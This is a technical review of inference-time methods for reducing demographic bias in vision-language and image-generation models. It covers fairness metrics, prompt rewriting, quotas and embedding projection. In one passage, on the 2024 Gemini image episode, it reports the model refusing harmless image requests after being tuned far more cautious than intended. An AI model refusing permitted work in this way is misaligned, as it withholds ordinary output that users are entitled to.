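# Reducing demographic bias in vision-language and image-generation models without retraining: prompt, representation and output interventions compared

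## Where demographic skew arises and how it is measured

A text-to-image generator is an AI model that turns a written request into a picture. Vision-language models sort photographs under written labels, find images that fit a search phrase, or answer questions about an image. Developers train both on enormous collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and the models reproduce patterns in those collections, including patterns about people. Demographic skew is an uneven share of demographic groups in the outputs for a request that specifies no group. For example, the prompt "a photo of a CEO" specifies no gender, race or age, yet a generator may return a dozen pictures with almost no women.

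One remedy is fine-tuning, further training that changes some or all of the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour). The alternative is an inference-time intervention, which leaves the weights unchanged and is applied while the model is in use. There are three kinds. Prompt interventions change the words the model receives. Representation interventions change the vectors it computes, in its encoders or inside the generator. Post-generation interventions select, re-rank, edit or rewrite the model's output. Researchers call all of these methods "debiasing", but they also use the word for the separate task of stopping a model from relying on language patterns or image backgrounds.

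### How CLIP compares a picture with a text

Much of the field depends on CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. OpenAI trained the encoders together on about 400 million captioned images so that the arrows for an image and its own caption point in similar directions and those for mismatched pairs do not.

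The score for a picture u and a text v is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives the cosine, which depends only on direction. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0. CLIP scores for a good match are much lower than 0.96, often around 0.3, so they are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

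To classify a photograph, a user writes candidate labels and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. To search a collection, the user ranks every image by its cosine similarity to the search phrase. If the vector for "a photo of a CEO" lies closer to pictures of men than to pictures of women, men fill the top of the results. There is evidence of this skew even for neutral words. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) describes a test by Wolfe and Caliskan in which CLIP was more likely to label white and male faces "person" and to give everyone else labels that mention race or gender.

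### From a prompt to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. A text encoder, often CLIP's, first converts the prompt into embeddings. FLUX.1-dev, a much-studied generator from Black Forest Labs, uses both CLIP and T5, a text-only language model, as *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) describes. The generator then fills a compressed image, the latent, with random noise. At each step, the main network predicts the noise from the noisy latent, the step's position in the sequence and the prompt's embeddings. The sampler removes part of that noise and passes the cleaner latent to the next step. After a few dozen steps, a decoder expands the latent into a full-resolution image.

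Newer models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 among them, use a variant with the name flow matching. In training, developers mix a picture x₀ with noise x₁ along a straight line,

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

and the network learns to predict the direction of that line, x₁ − x₀. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction back to t = 0.

To make pictures follow the prompt more closely, many generators apply classifier-free guidance. The network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt's embeddings c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

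ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

Here ε is the predicted noise and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran four generations of Stable Diffusion with typical settings of w = 7.5 and 30 steps. If the difference between the predictions for "CEO" and the empty prompt includes a shift towards male faces, w multiplies that shift along with the shifts towards suits and offices. FLUX.1-dev makes a single prediction per step and takes the guidance scale as an extra input.

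The main network comes in two designs. The older U-Net shrinks the image features to a narrow middle layer and then expands them again. The prompt enters through cross-attention, in which the image features draw on text features that stay fixed. The newer multimodal diffusion transformer sends image and text through one stack of layers, where each can alter the other. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many earlier correction methods do not carry over to the transformer because they relied on the U-Net's middle layer or its separate cross-attention maps.

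### Where "a photo of a CEO" picks up a gender

A prompt intervention edits prompts that leave gender unspecified, for example by adding "female" to a share of them before the model runs.

The text encoder is the next place skew can arise. If "CEO" appeared mostly with men in its training data, the embedding already skews male before the first denoising step. A representation intervention can act at this point by removing or adding a direction in the embedding.

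The main network is a separate source of skew. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), attributes amplification to this network because training rewards the most probable rendering of a prompt, so a majority in the data can become nearly all of the output. As an example, it cites Seshadri and colleagues, who found that women made up about 10% of generated pictures of engineers but 25% of those in the training set. The survey also argues that compressing images into a latent can discard details of skin tone or facial structure that were rare in training. This is plausible, but the survey cites no measurement of it.

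Demographic skew appears early in the generation process. *OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) measured how far each generation step moves the latent towards an attribute. It compared the step's direction with the difference between two predictions, one for a description with the attribute and one for a description without it. In a FLUX.1-dev example for "a photo of an Iranian person", age and beard formed within the first three steps, gender emerged at step seven, and almost nothing changed after step 20. Interventions inside the generator therefore have few steps in which to change these attributes.

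In transformer generators, text features that start neutral may not stay neutral. Chen and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3 three times from the same noise, using a neutral occupation prompt, a version that named the stereotyped group and a version that named the opposite group. The neutral prompt's text features quickly drifted towards those of the stereotyped prompt. When the researchers altered only the image features, the text features changed too, which supports their interpretation that image and text reinforce each other. These results also count against the assumption that a neutral text embedding is enough to prevent skew.

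Post-generation interventions act on the finished image, after the latent has been decoded into pixels and the CEO's face is visible. One such intervention generates forty candidate images and keeps a demographically balanced set of four.

### Putting a number on skew

For image generators, a convenient measure is the fairness score that Chen and colleagues use. Let k be the number of groups and p_i the share of group i among the generated pictures. Then

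F = 1 − Σ|p_i − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

The sum is the total distance of the groups' shares from an equal share. The denominator is the largest possible value of that sum, reached when every picture shows the same group. F therefore ranges from 0 (only one group appears) to 1 (all groups appear equally often).

Suppose the CEO prompt yields 11 men and 1 woman in 12 images. With k = 2, the shares 11/12 and 1/12 each differ from 1/2 by 5/12, so the sum is 10/12. The denominator is 2 × 1/2 = 1, so F = 1 − 0.833 = 0.167. For two groups, F is twice the minority's share, so a published score of F = 0.6 means a 70–30 split. In small samples, one image can change F substantially. Here, a second woman among the twelve would have doubled it.

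F depends on whether researchers compute it for each prompt or over a pooled set. A generator that drew every CEO as a man and every nurse as a woman would score 0 on each prompt but a perfect 1 on the two prompts pooled.

Classification needs a different measure, because there the pictures are given and the model supplies the labels. The demographic-parity gap compares how often two groups receive the same label ŷ:

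gap = |P(ŷ = CEO | man) − P(ŷ = CEO | woman)|

If CLIP labels 30% of men's portraits and 18% of women's portraits "CEO", the gap is 0.12. Zero is parity.

For image search the usual measure is Skew@100, which looks at the first 100 results:

Skew@100 for group g = ln(share of g in the top 100 / target share of g)

If men make up 80 of the top 100 results and the target is one half, the skew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for men and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for women. A group at its target has a skew of 0. Papers often report only the largest value across all groups, called MaxSkew@100.

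### Equal shares or real-world shares

The 1/k term makes equal shares the target of the fairness score. The main alternative is the real-world share, usually taken from census or labour statistics. Women make up 31% of US chief executives, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that Gupta and Brown use. A generator that matched this share would score F = 0.62. One that drew men and women equally often would score F = 1 but overrepresent women by 19 percentage points relative to their real-world share.

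Measures exist for the real-world target too. Gupta and Brown subtract the workforce share of women from the generated share, which for the 11-to-1 case gives 8.3 − 31 = −22.7 points. Dehdashtian and colleagues use a one-sided version,

Ψ = max(0, generated share − real share)

and apply it only to the attribute that the stereotype favours. For male CEOs Ψ is 91.7 − 69 = 22.7 points. A generator that drew only female CEOs would get Ψ = 0, because on their definition this is a skew and not a stereotype.

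Demographic skew can be measured against equal shares or real-world shares, but no measurement can settle which target is right. Equal shares keep today's inequalities out of the images but misrepresent some occupations, while real-world shares reflect the present workforce and perpetuate its inequalities. Smith and colleagues found that most papers adopt one target or the other without defending it, and they object that either choice assumes a view of what is fair. They add that a generator can produce a 50–50 split and still serve one group worse. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, decline to define an "unbiased" model and instead report distance from US census shares. The choice of measure can also change how models rank. Of the three generators they tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was furthest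 from the census shares overall but produced the widest range of skin tones.

Equal shares and real-world shares are each unsuitable targets in some cases. Dehdashtian and colleagues note that with equal shares, half of all pictures of Iranians would show someone in a turban, although 0.2% of Iranians wear one. Real-world shares require a reliable figure for the right population. "Cleaner" could mean US janitors (29% female) or US housekeepers (89% female), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted figure of 46%. The *OASIS* comparison uses 50% as the real share of Mexicans who wear a sombrero, which looks more like a placeholder than a statistic.

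Smith and colleagues found few studies that state how small a demographic gap must be to count as fair, so researchers can claim to have achieved fairness when they have only reduced the gap.

### Who does the counting

All of these scores require labeling the people in each image by demographic group. For thousands of images, researchers use an attribute classifier, a model that guesses a person's apparent gender, race or age. DeepFace and FairFace are common choices. Dehdashtian and colleagues use CLIP itself, labeling each image with whichever of two descriptions, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", has the higher cosine similarity to the image. Mucher and colleagues give each image to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, and ask it to choose one of five racial categories.

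These labels describe how a viewer would perceive the person in a generated image, since that person has no actual gender identity or ancestry. The categories are crude. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) found that only 6 of 36 papers looked beyond two genders. *Embedding Arithmetic* uses two because it found no datasets or trained detectors for others. There is no agreed list of racial categories. *Embedding Arithmetic* uses four, while Gupta and Brown report six. Because the fairness score depends on the number of categories, k, race scores from papers with different lists are not comparable.

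Classifiers also make mistakes. DeepFace learned mainly from real photographs, and generated faces can differ from those. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports a check of 50 generated images in which one author, judging by eye, agreed with DeepFace on 48. That is reassuring for large gaps but much less so for small ones. If a generator drew only men and the classifier labelled 4% of them as women, the measured score would be F = 0.08. Chen and colleagues, who also count with DeepFace, measured 0.084 for gender on unmodified FLUX.1-dev. Scores that low cannot distinguish few women from none, though a rise to 0.6 is far too large for this kind of error to explain. Counting with CLIP raises a further concern because CLIP has its own biases and may also have conditioned the generator.

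### Checking that the pictures are still good

A correction that ruins the image or ignores the request is no use, so papers report quality next to skew. The commonest check is prompt fidelity, how well an image matches the request. CLIPScore rescales the cosine between image and prompt:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, prompt), 0)

Some papers report the bare cosine, or multiply by 100, so only values from the same paper are safe to compare.

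MUSIQ is a neural network that scores image quality from the picture alone. Its developers trained it to predict human ratings of image quality, so it has no short formula. Higher scores are better.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a whole set of generated images with a reference set of real ones. A standard image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector, and the formula compares the mean μ and covariance matrix C of the two sets, with r for real and g for generated:

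FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

Lower FID scores are better, but the choice of reference images matters. If they show mostly white men, a generator's FID can worsen simply because its output has become more balanced.

Recall measures variety. It is the share of real images whose vectors fall inside the region that the generated images cover. Each generated image covers the space out to its k-th nearest generated neighbour, where k is a small number the tester picks, such as 3. A generator that only alternated between one man's face and one woman's face would have low recall, even though it could earn a fairness score of F = 1.

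Chen and colleagues combine fairness and quality into one score, T. They divide CLIPScore and MUSIQ by the unmodified model's values, take the geometric mean U of the two ratios, and compute T = 2FU / (F + U), where F is the fairness score. The smaller input dominates this harmonic mean, and it is usually F, so T mostly reflects fairness. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) collected user ratings for five generators and found that they agreed only partially with the established metrics.

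### Current generators without correction

Balestrio gave two commercial generators the most neutral prompts available and collected 3,200 images in January 2026. DeepFace classified more than 96% of the people in them as white. The two generators skewed in opposite directions on gender.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
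| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Over all four prompts, F is 0.59 for GPT Image 1.5 and 0.13 for the Gemini model. Pooling the two models' results raises F to 0.77, which looks respectable but doesn't describe either model. The GPT column also shows that single-prompt audits can mislead, since swapping near-synonyms in the prompt turned a male majority into a female one.

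Gupta and Brown tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, producing 8,000 images in all. Men made up 76.4% of the people shown overall and 57.6% in occupations where women are the historical majority. The male share rose from 77.0% in version 1.5 to 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so newer versions were not consistently more balanced by gender. The SDXL figure may be less reliable because Gupta and Brown generated all images at 512 × 512 pixels, while SDXL was designed for 1,024 × 1,024. The share of white faces rose slightly over the four generations, from 56.7% to 62.0%.

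Skew varies widely among more recent models. *EmergencyBias* (2026) scored seven generators on emergency and everyday scenes, with a higher score meaning more skew. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image had the lowest overall score, 17.55, and the open-weight Qwen-Image-2512 had the highest, 37.12. Gender skew differed most between models, and emergency scenes increased the skew.

Reducing skew on one prompt may not reduce it on similar prompts. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 drew 78% of doctors as men, compared with 93% for Stable Diffusion 2. They suspect that Stable Diffusion 3's developers had balanced the training data for this much-criticised prompt. When the prompt was "Iranian doctor", however, the model drew only men.

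## Changing the prompt of an image generator

A generator that draws only men for "Iranian doctor" will usually draw a woman if the prompt includes "female". Prompt interventions rely on this, and they work even on commercial products whose internals only the company can access. The simplest version adds the same sentence to every request. More elaborate versions use a language model to decide which requests need editing and how often to name each group.

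### A general appeal or a named group

Bansal and colleagues studied general appeals in *How Well Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022). An "ethical intervention" of this kind names no particular group. It might be a clause stating that anyone can be a doctor irrespective of gender. The alternative is to name a group, with software picking "female" or "male" at random for each image and inserting the word into the prompt. According to Smith and colleagues, some systems do this automatically when they detect an occupation with no group specified.

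In *FairImagen*, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Stable Diffusion 3, generating twelve images for each of 100 occupations. The first approach was an appeal such as "Please avoid gender bias." For the second, they wrote a prompt for each group and divided the images evenly among these prompts. They used DeepFace to count how many images showed each group. The scores below use the fairness formula F.

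| Prompt | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.165 |
| With an appeal | 0.292 | 0.266 | 0.202 |
| With a group term for each image | 0.732 | 0.444 | 0.210 |

For gender, the appeal raised the minority's share from about 8% to 15%, while group terms raised it to 37%. The standard deviation across ten random seeds was below 0.02, so the difference between the two is not noise.

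Naming a group helped less with race. Twelve images cannot divide equally among five racial groups, which explains some of the shortfall, but the best possible split for one occupation still scores 0.875. Group terms barely changed the age score. DeepFace can evidently detect changes in age, because a method that edits the text embedding reached 0.45 in the same test, so the generator probably responded weakly to the age words.

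One likely reason an appeal such as "Please avoid gender bias" does so little is that text encoders such as CLIP learned from captions, which describe what is visible. The word "female" accompanies many pictures of women, but the appeal accompanies almost no pictures, so it gives the generator no clear direction towards any group.

The other reason is that balance is a property of a set, and the generator draws each image separately, with no record of whether the previous seven showed women. Even if it followed the appeal perfectly, it could only change the odds for each image. With a group term, software outside the generator chooses the group for each image and so controls the overall share. Both reasons are inferences from how these systems work, but they fit the numbers.

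The appeal also reduced prompt fidelity slightly more than group terms did. In the gender test, CLIPScore fell from 0.785 to 0.755 with the appeal and to 0.766 with group terms. Neither edit lowered the MUSIQ score for image quality.

Fu and colleagues nevertheless treat the group-term method as an upper bound rather than a practical option, because they say someone has to write every prompt by hand. This objection is weak, since a language model can write the prompts.

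### Detecting what the prompt leaves open

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, automate the work and give it a probabilistic form. Let y be the prompt, x the picture and z an attribute such as gender. The generator's behaviour is then a mixture:

p(x | y) = Σ_z p(x | z, y) p(z | y)

For "nurse", the sum has one term for female nurses, one for male nurses and so on. Each term multiplies the probability of a particular picture, given that gender, by the share of nurses the generator draws with that gender. The demographic skew is in those shares, p(z | y). An appeal changes y, but the generator still supplies the shares. FairT2I replaces them with a distribution that the operator chooses, samples one value from it and adds that value to the prompt.

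Sakurai and Sato connect this to the denoising process through the score, the direction in which a noisy picture must change to become more probable:

∇ log p(x | y) = Σ_z p(z | x, y) ∇ log p(x | z, y)

The weights p(z | x, y) depend on the half-finished picture and are hard to compute, so Sakurai and Sato substitute p(z | y). They justify this by assuming that, for a given prompt, the attribute and the picture are independent. That can't be literally true, because a half-finished picture of a woman is strong evidence about gender. If the two were independent, adding "female" to a prompt would change nothing.

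The method does not need this assumption. If the generator renders the added word faithfully, drawing z once and keeping it through every denoising step samples from the mixture in the first formula. Averaging the directions for all groups at every step would be worse, because it would push each picture towards a blend of the groups.

The operator's distribution takes this form:

p(z | y) = exp(s(y, z)/T) / Σ_z′ exp(s(y, z′)/T)

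Here s(y, z) measures how well a value fits the prompt, and T is a temperature that flattens the distribution as it rises. If s is the logarithm of each group's workforce share, T = 1 reproduces the workforce shares. For US chief executives, T = 2 would raise the share of women from 31% to about 40%, and a very large T would bring it close to half. Adjusting T can therefore produce any target between workforce shares and equal shares, the two that researchers disagree over, although Sakurai and Sato tested only equal shares.

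A language model supplies the list of attributes. It is instructed to identify the attributes an image generator would fill in on its own, list all the possible values of each, and leave out any attribute with only one possible value. The list is specific to each prompt, so it can include attributes unrelated to demographics, such as colour.

### Eight images of a nurse

Suppose a user requests eight images of a nurse. Without an intervention, the generator receives "a portrait photo of a nurse" eight times. With one, the language model first reports that the prompt leaves gender and race open. To keep the example small, let the list contain two genders and four racial groups, and let the target be equal shares. Crossing the two attributes gives eight combinations, one for each image:

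| Image | Prompt sent to the generator |
|---|---|
| 1 | a portrait photo of a nurse, gender: female, race: Asian |
| 2 | a portrait photo of a nurse, gender: male, race: Asian |
| 3 | a portrait photo of a nurse, gender: female, race: Black |
| 4 | a portrait photo of a nurse, gender: male, race: Black |
| 5 | a portrait photo of a nurse, gender: female, race: Latino |
| 6 | a portrait photo of a nurse, gender: male, race: Latino |
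| 7 | a portrait photo of a nurse, gender: female, race: white |
| 8 | a portrait photo of a nurse, gender: male, race: white |

This table uses a quota, with each combination appearing exactly once. FairT2I draws at random instead, which makes a large difference in small sets. If a fair coin decides the gender of each nurse, only 27% of eight-image sets contain four women and four men, and 7% contain at least seven of one gender. The average F across all eight-image sets drawn this way is 0.73, even though the procedure produces equal proportions of women and men in the long run.

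Sakurai and Sato generated 210 pictures of nurses with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large under each of three conditions. They labelled each picture by comparing it with reference portraits of known gender and ethnicity. They reported that 77% of the nurses from the unmodified generator were women, but their detailed counts include at least 199 women out of 210, or 95%. When GPT-4o listed the attributes, at least 95 of the 210 nurses were men. When DeepSeek-V3 listed them, at least 198 were women, so that version of the intervention had no visible effect on gender.

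They describe the DeepSeek result as overcorrection, but that term doesn't fit a result in which the majority stayed the same. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation. DeepSeek listed "female" as the only gender for 14 of the 131 occupations they tested, and "male" as the only gender for another 21. If "nurse" was one of the 14, the sampler could not have selected men, and the language model would have reintroduced the stereotype that the method is meant to remove.

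The results for other occupations were better. White men made up 85.7% of the CEOs produced by the unmodified generator, while with GPT-4o no combination of gender and ethnicity exceeded 13.8%. The finer labels are not very reliable, though, because the most common label for the unmodified generator's CEOs switched from "Caucasian man" to "White man" when Sakurai and Sato compared each picture with seven reference portraits instead of five.

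Twenty people also rated grids of nine images on a five-point scale. On the occupation prompts, GPT-4o's version raised the average diversity rating from 2.79 to 3.92. Image quality was essentially unchanged, at 3.96 against 3.97. Adherence to the prompt fell slightly, from 4.08 to 3.79, because the prompt now included words that the user did not write.

### A target the user chooses

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) lets the user choose what share of the images should show each demographic group. The user can pick equal shares, US or worldwide statistics, or a custom distribution. If the user picks statistics, GPT-4o returns a list of groups, their shares, its sources and a confidence score. The system logs all of this, so anyone can later compare the images with the declared target. The lookup adds 300 to 500 milliseconds for each new prompt.

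The system then divides a fixed number of images N among the groups according to their target shares q_i:

N_i ≈ q_i N

In one example for "doctor", GPT-4o returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. Rounding these shares to a set of eight images gives four white doctors, two Asian doctors, two from other groups and no Black doctors. Random draws from the same shares would include at least one Black doctor in 38% of such sets. Quotas are therefore better for equal shares, but they can exclude a minority from small sets when the target follows real-world statistics.

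Nizam and Davis ran their main test on Realistic Vision 5.1, a photorealistic variant of Stable Diffusion, with fifty images per condition for each of thirty occupations. They measured skin tone on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the lightest skin (I) to the darkest (VI). Without an intervention, types V and VI made up less than 2% of the people in high-status occupations and more than 48% in low-status ones. When the target was equal shares, types V and VI rose to 30% of the people in high-status occupations.

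To summarise the distance from a target, Nizam and Davis add up the squared differences between the observed shares p_i and the target shares:

Alignment error = Σ (p_i − q_i)²

With three groups (light, medium and dark) and equal targets, the error is 0 for a perfect match and 0.67 if everyone falls into one group. The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030 on Realistic Vision, from 0.147 to 0.013 on SDXL Turbo, and by smaller amounts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 2, where it had started lower.

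The occupation prompts name racial groups but the error measures skin tone, a mismatch that Nizam and Davis acknowledge. Equal numbers of white, Asian and Black doctors need not produce equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin, so a low error depends partly on which groups GPT-4o listed.

A quota also controls only the prompts. Nizam and Davis write that their quota meets the target regardless of the generator's tendencies, but another of their results is evidence against this. They ran Bansal and colleagues' method, which they describe as relying on hard-coded prompt variations, on the same generator. People with dark skin then made up 78% of the people in high-status occupations and 93% in low-status ones, against a target of one third. The average error was 0.378, almost three times that of the unmodified generator.

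They attribute this to captions, which often mention dark skin but seldom mention light skin because photographers and captioners treat it as the default. A request for dark skin then has a strong effect, while a request for light skin has very little. If so, dividing prompts equally between skin tones will not reliably divide the pictures equally, and an operator has to count the results and adjust the quota. The imbalance in captions would also help explain why their method's largest error on Realistic Vision, 0.039, was in low-status occupations, where the generator already tended towards darker skin.

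Some requests have no sensible statistics to base the shares on. When GPT-4o's confidence is low, the system falls back on equal shares of the six skin types, unless the user has set another default. Without this intervention, more than 80% of the people generated for prompts such as "a smiling person" had skin type I or II, and the fallback brought the six types close to equal shares. For "a person suspected of a crime", the generator skewed towards dark skin, and the fallback brought each type's share within two percentage points of its target.

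Nizam and Davis point out that whoever sets the target could use the same mechanism to remove a group from the pictures altogether. They did not check whether group terms changed clothing, setting or facial expression along with skin tone, so a set of pictures could meet its target and still stereotype the people in it.

### Prompt rewriting in products

In 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2's handling of prompts, such as "firefighter", that described a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were twelve times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the absolute improvement is unclear. It said the change was made at the "system level" but did not explain how it worked. Adding demographic terms to these prompts would be consistent with that description, but there is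 no proof that OpenAI did so.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT writes the prompt that DALL·E 3 receives and fills in details when the user's request is vague. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to produce more varied descriptions. The Decoder reported that users could obtain these instructions by asking for them, and that they included a requirement to specify gender and race in areas with traditional biases, such as professions.

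This is also an appeal, but OpenAI gives it to a language model that can turn it into explicit terms for demographic groups, so the image generator never has to interpret the word "bias".

OpenAI compared several ways of rewriting prompts by scoring how closely the results matched its guidelines. The scores are only meaningful relative to one another. New instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the new instructions alone, citing latency, performance and user experience, so the product had about a fifth of the improvement measured with both changes.

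Early versions of rewriting also had side effects, sometimes adding people to scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to non-human subjects. A group term meant for one person could also affect how another looked. In a concert scene, OpenAI specified a guitarist's ethnicity but not that of the woman playing the violin beside him. When the guitarist was "Asian", the violinist also looked Asian, but "African" had no such effect. Setting a quota for one person in a picture can therefore change the demographics of the others, to a degree that depends on the group specified.

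OpenAI built its next image generator into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares it with DALL·E 3 on prompts that don't specify demographics. For pictures of one person, the share of men fell from 86% to 79% and the share of people classified as white fell from 90% to 67%. This is an improvement, but 79% men still corresponds to an F of only 0.42. To improve this further, OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would change the weights rather than the prompt.

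The 86% figure for men in DALL·E 3's images also contrasts with the early trial, where the pictures were mostly of women. The system had changed between the two, and trial users wrote their own requests, while the later evaluation used prompts such as "a doctor". Either difference could explain the reversal, and a prompt rule that OpenAI tuned on one kind of request might not work as well on the other.

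OpenAI's more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) evaluate the blocking of sexual, violent, hateful and other prohibited images, but not demographic representation. Outside readers cannot tell from them whether OpenAI still rewrites prompts for diversity, or how well any such rewriting works.

Changing the prompt doesn't remove the generator's skew, which reappears whenever someone uses the generator without the rewriting. Smith and colleagues call prompt changes a "superficial patch" for this reason. They add that the method makes users responsible for fairness, which is true when people have to write "female engineer" themselves but hardly when a product edits prompts automatically.

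### The Gemini episode and over-correction

Over-correction adds variety to a request that already determines who should appear. The best-known case is Google's Gemini app, which gained image generation through the Imagen 2 model in February 2024. According to Gizmodo (2024), many people were outraged at pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and at Gemini's apparent refusal to generate images of white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Elon Musk was among the critics who called the company "woke". Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch.

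In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explains that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who requests football players, or a person walking a dog, may well want such a range. However, the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan attributes the inaccurate pictures to this failure, and the refusals of harmless prompts to the model having become far more cautious than Google intended.

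Raghavan mentions only "tuning" and does not say whether Google edited prompts, changed the model's weights or did both. The episode is good evidence that a diversity correction can fail on historical requests, but weaker evidence against prompt rewriting in particular.

Fu and colleagues tested prompt rewriting on requests that traditionally imply a man, including "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". Most methods still produced mainly men. Adding a demographic group term to each image's prompt slightly increased the share of women across these requests, and the blacksmith pictures included women. Their own method, FairImagen, uses projection to remove demographic directions from the prompt's embedding, and its blacksmiths were still mostly men.

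Fu and colleagues conclude that projection preserves a strong gender association in the prompt, while inserted terms override it. This is plausible, but they used only a few prompts, and their group-term method had no step for deciding when to leave a prompt unchanged. Projection was also the weaker correction on ordinary occupations, with a gender score of 0.56 against 0.732, so it may preserve these associations partly because it has less effect in general. The prompts also aren't all comparable. Only men have been pope or king of France, whereas blacksmithing was a trade that men dominated, so a woman at a medieval forge is unlikely rather than impossible.

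Raghavan responds to the criticism by keeping the correction but narrowing it. On this view, variety was the right aim for football players, but the system failed to make an exception for Vikings. OpenAI's GPT-4o addendum adds that the model should provide a historically inaccurate picture if a user explicitly requests one, so the inaccuracy is a fault only when the user didn't ask for it.

### Checking whether the prompt settles who appears

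Before adding group terms, a narrower correction has to check whether the prompt leaves the demographic group open. An explicit group, as in "a Black teacher in a classroom", is easy to detect. A named person, an official position or a historical setting can also imply a group, but recognizing this takes background knowledge, which is a reason to use a language model for the check instead of a keyword list.

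DALL·E 3 includes a check of this kind. ChatGPT transforms a prompt only if it is "ungrounded", meaning that it leaves important details unspecified. FairT2I also includes one, an instruction for the language model to drop any attribute with only one possible value. For "the King of France", the model should find only one possible gender and drop that attribute.

The DeepSeek result shows that such a check can also fail in the other direction. A language model that assumes "nurse" specifies a gender leaves an ordinary request uncorrected, but assuming that "Viking" leaves race open leads to the pictures that embarrassed Google. Making the check more cautious reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so testing it only on ordinary occupations or only on historical requests can make a poor check look good.

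The confidence score in Nizam and Davis's system measures whether GPT-4o has reliable statistics, not whether the prompt determines who should appear. There are no workforce statistics for medieval kings, so GPT-4o might report low confidence, and the default rule would then give a king an equal chance of having each of the six skin types. Nizam and Davis tested occupations and general descriptions such as "a smiling person", so their results don't show how often this would happen. A separate check for historical context before the search for statistics would prevent this.

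OpenAI's GPT-4o evaluation is unusual in measuring both kinds of error. Alongside the open prompts, OpenAI used prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which it expected no demographic variation, and counted how often the images had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o scored 97%. GPT-4o also produced more varied images for the open prompts, which suggests that greater variety need not reduce accuracy. These improvements may not come from a better check on the prompt, though, because OpenAI replaced the whole image generator between the two systems.

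## Removing demographic directions from CLIP embeddings

A representation intervention can correct a prompt's embedding without changing its words. In image search with CLIP, the aim is to remove whatever places the query "a photo of a CEO" closer to pictures of men than to pictures of women. The edit usually takes one small matrix multiplication per query. It is harder to find which part of the vector encodes gender and to decide how much of it to remove.

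### Deriving the projection

Take the embeddings of two prompts that differ only in gender, "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". Subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share and leaves an attribute direction, a = p_man − p_woman. The part of a query embedding z that lies along a is (a · z / a · a) a, and projection subtracts it:

z′ = z − (a · z / a · a) a

Now a · z′ = 0, or equivalently z′ · p_man = z′ · p_woman, so the edited query is equally similar to both prompts.

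An attribute with more than two groups, such as race, needs several directions, one for each group after the first. Let these be the columns of a matrix A. The part of z to remove is the combination of columns, Ac, that comes closest to z. At the closest point the remainder z − Ac is at right angles to every column, so Aᵀ(z − Ac) = 0. Solving for the coefficients gives c = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz, and subtracting Ac from z gives

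z′ = Pz, with P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. P does not depend on the query, so an operator can compute it once and apply it to every search.

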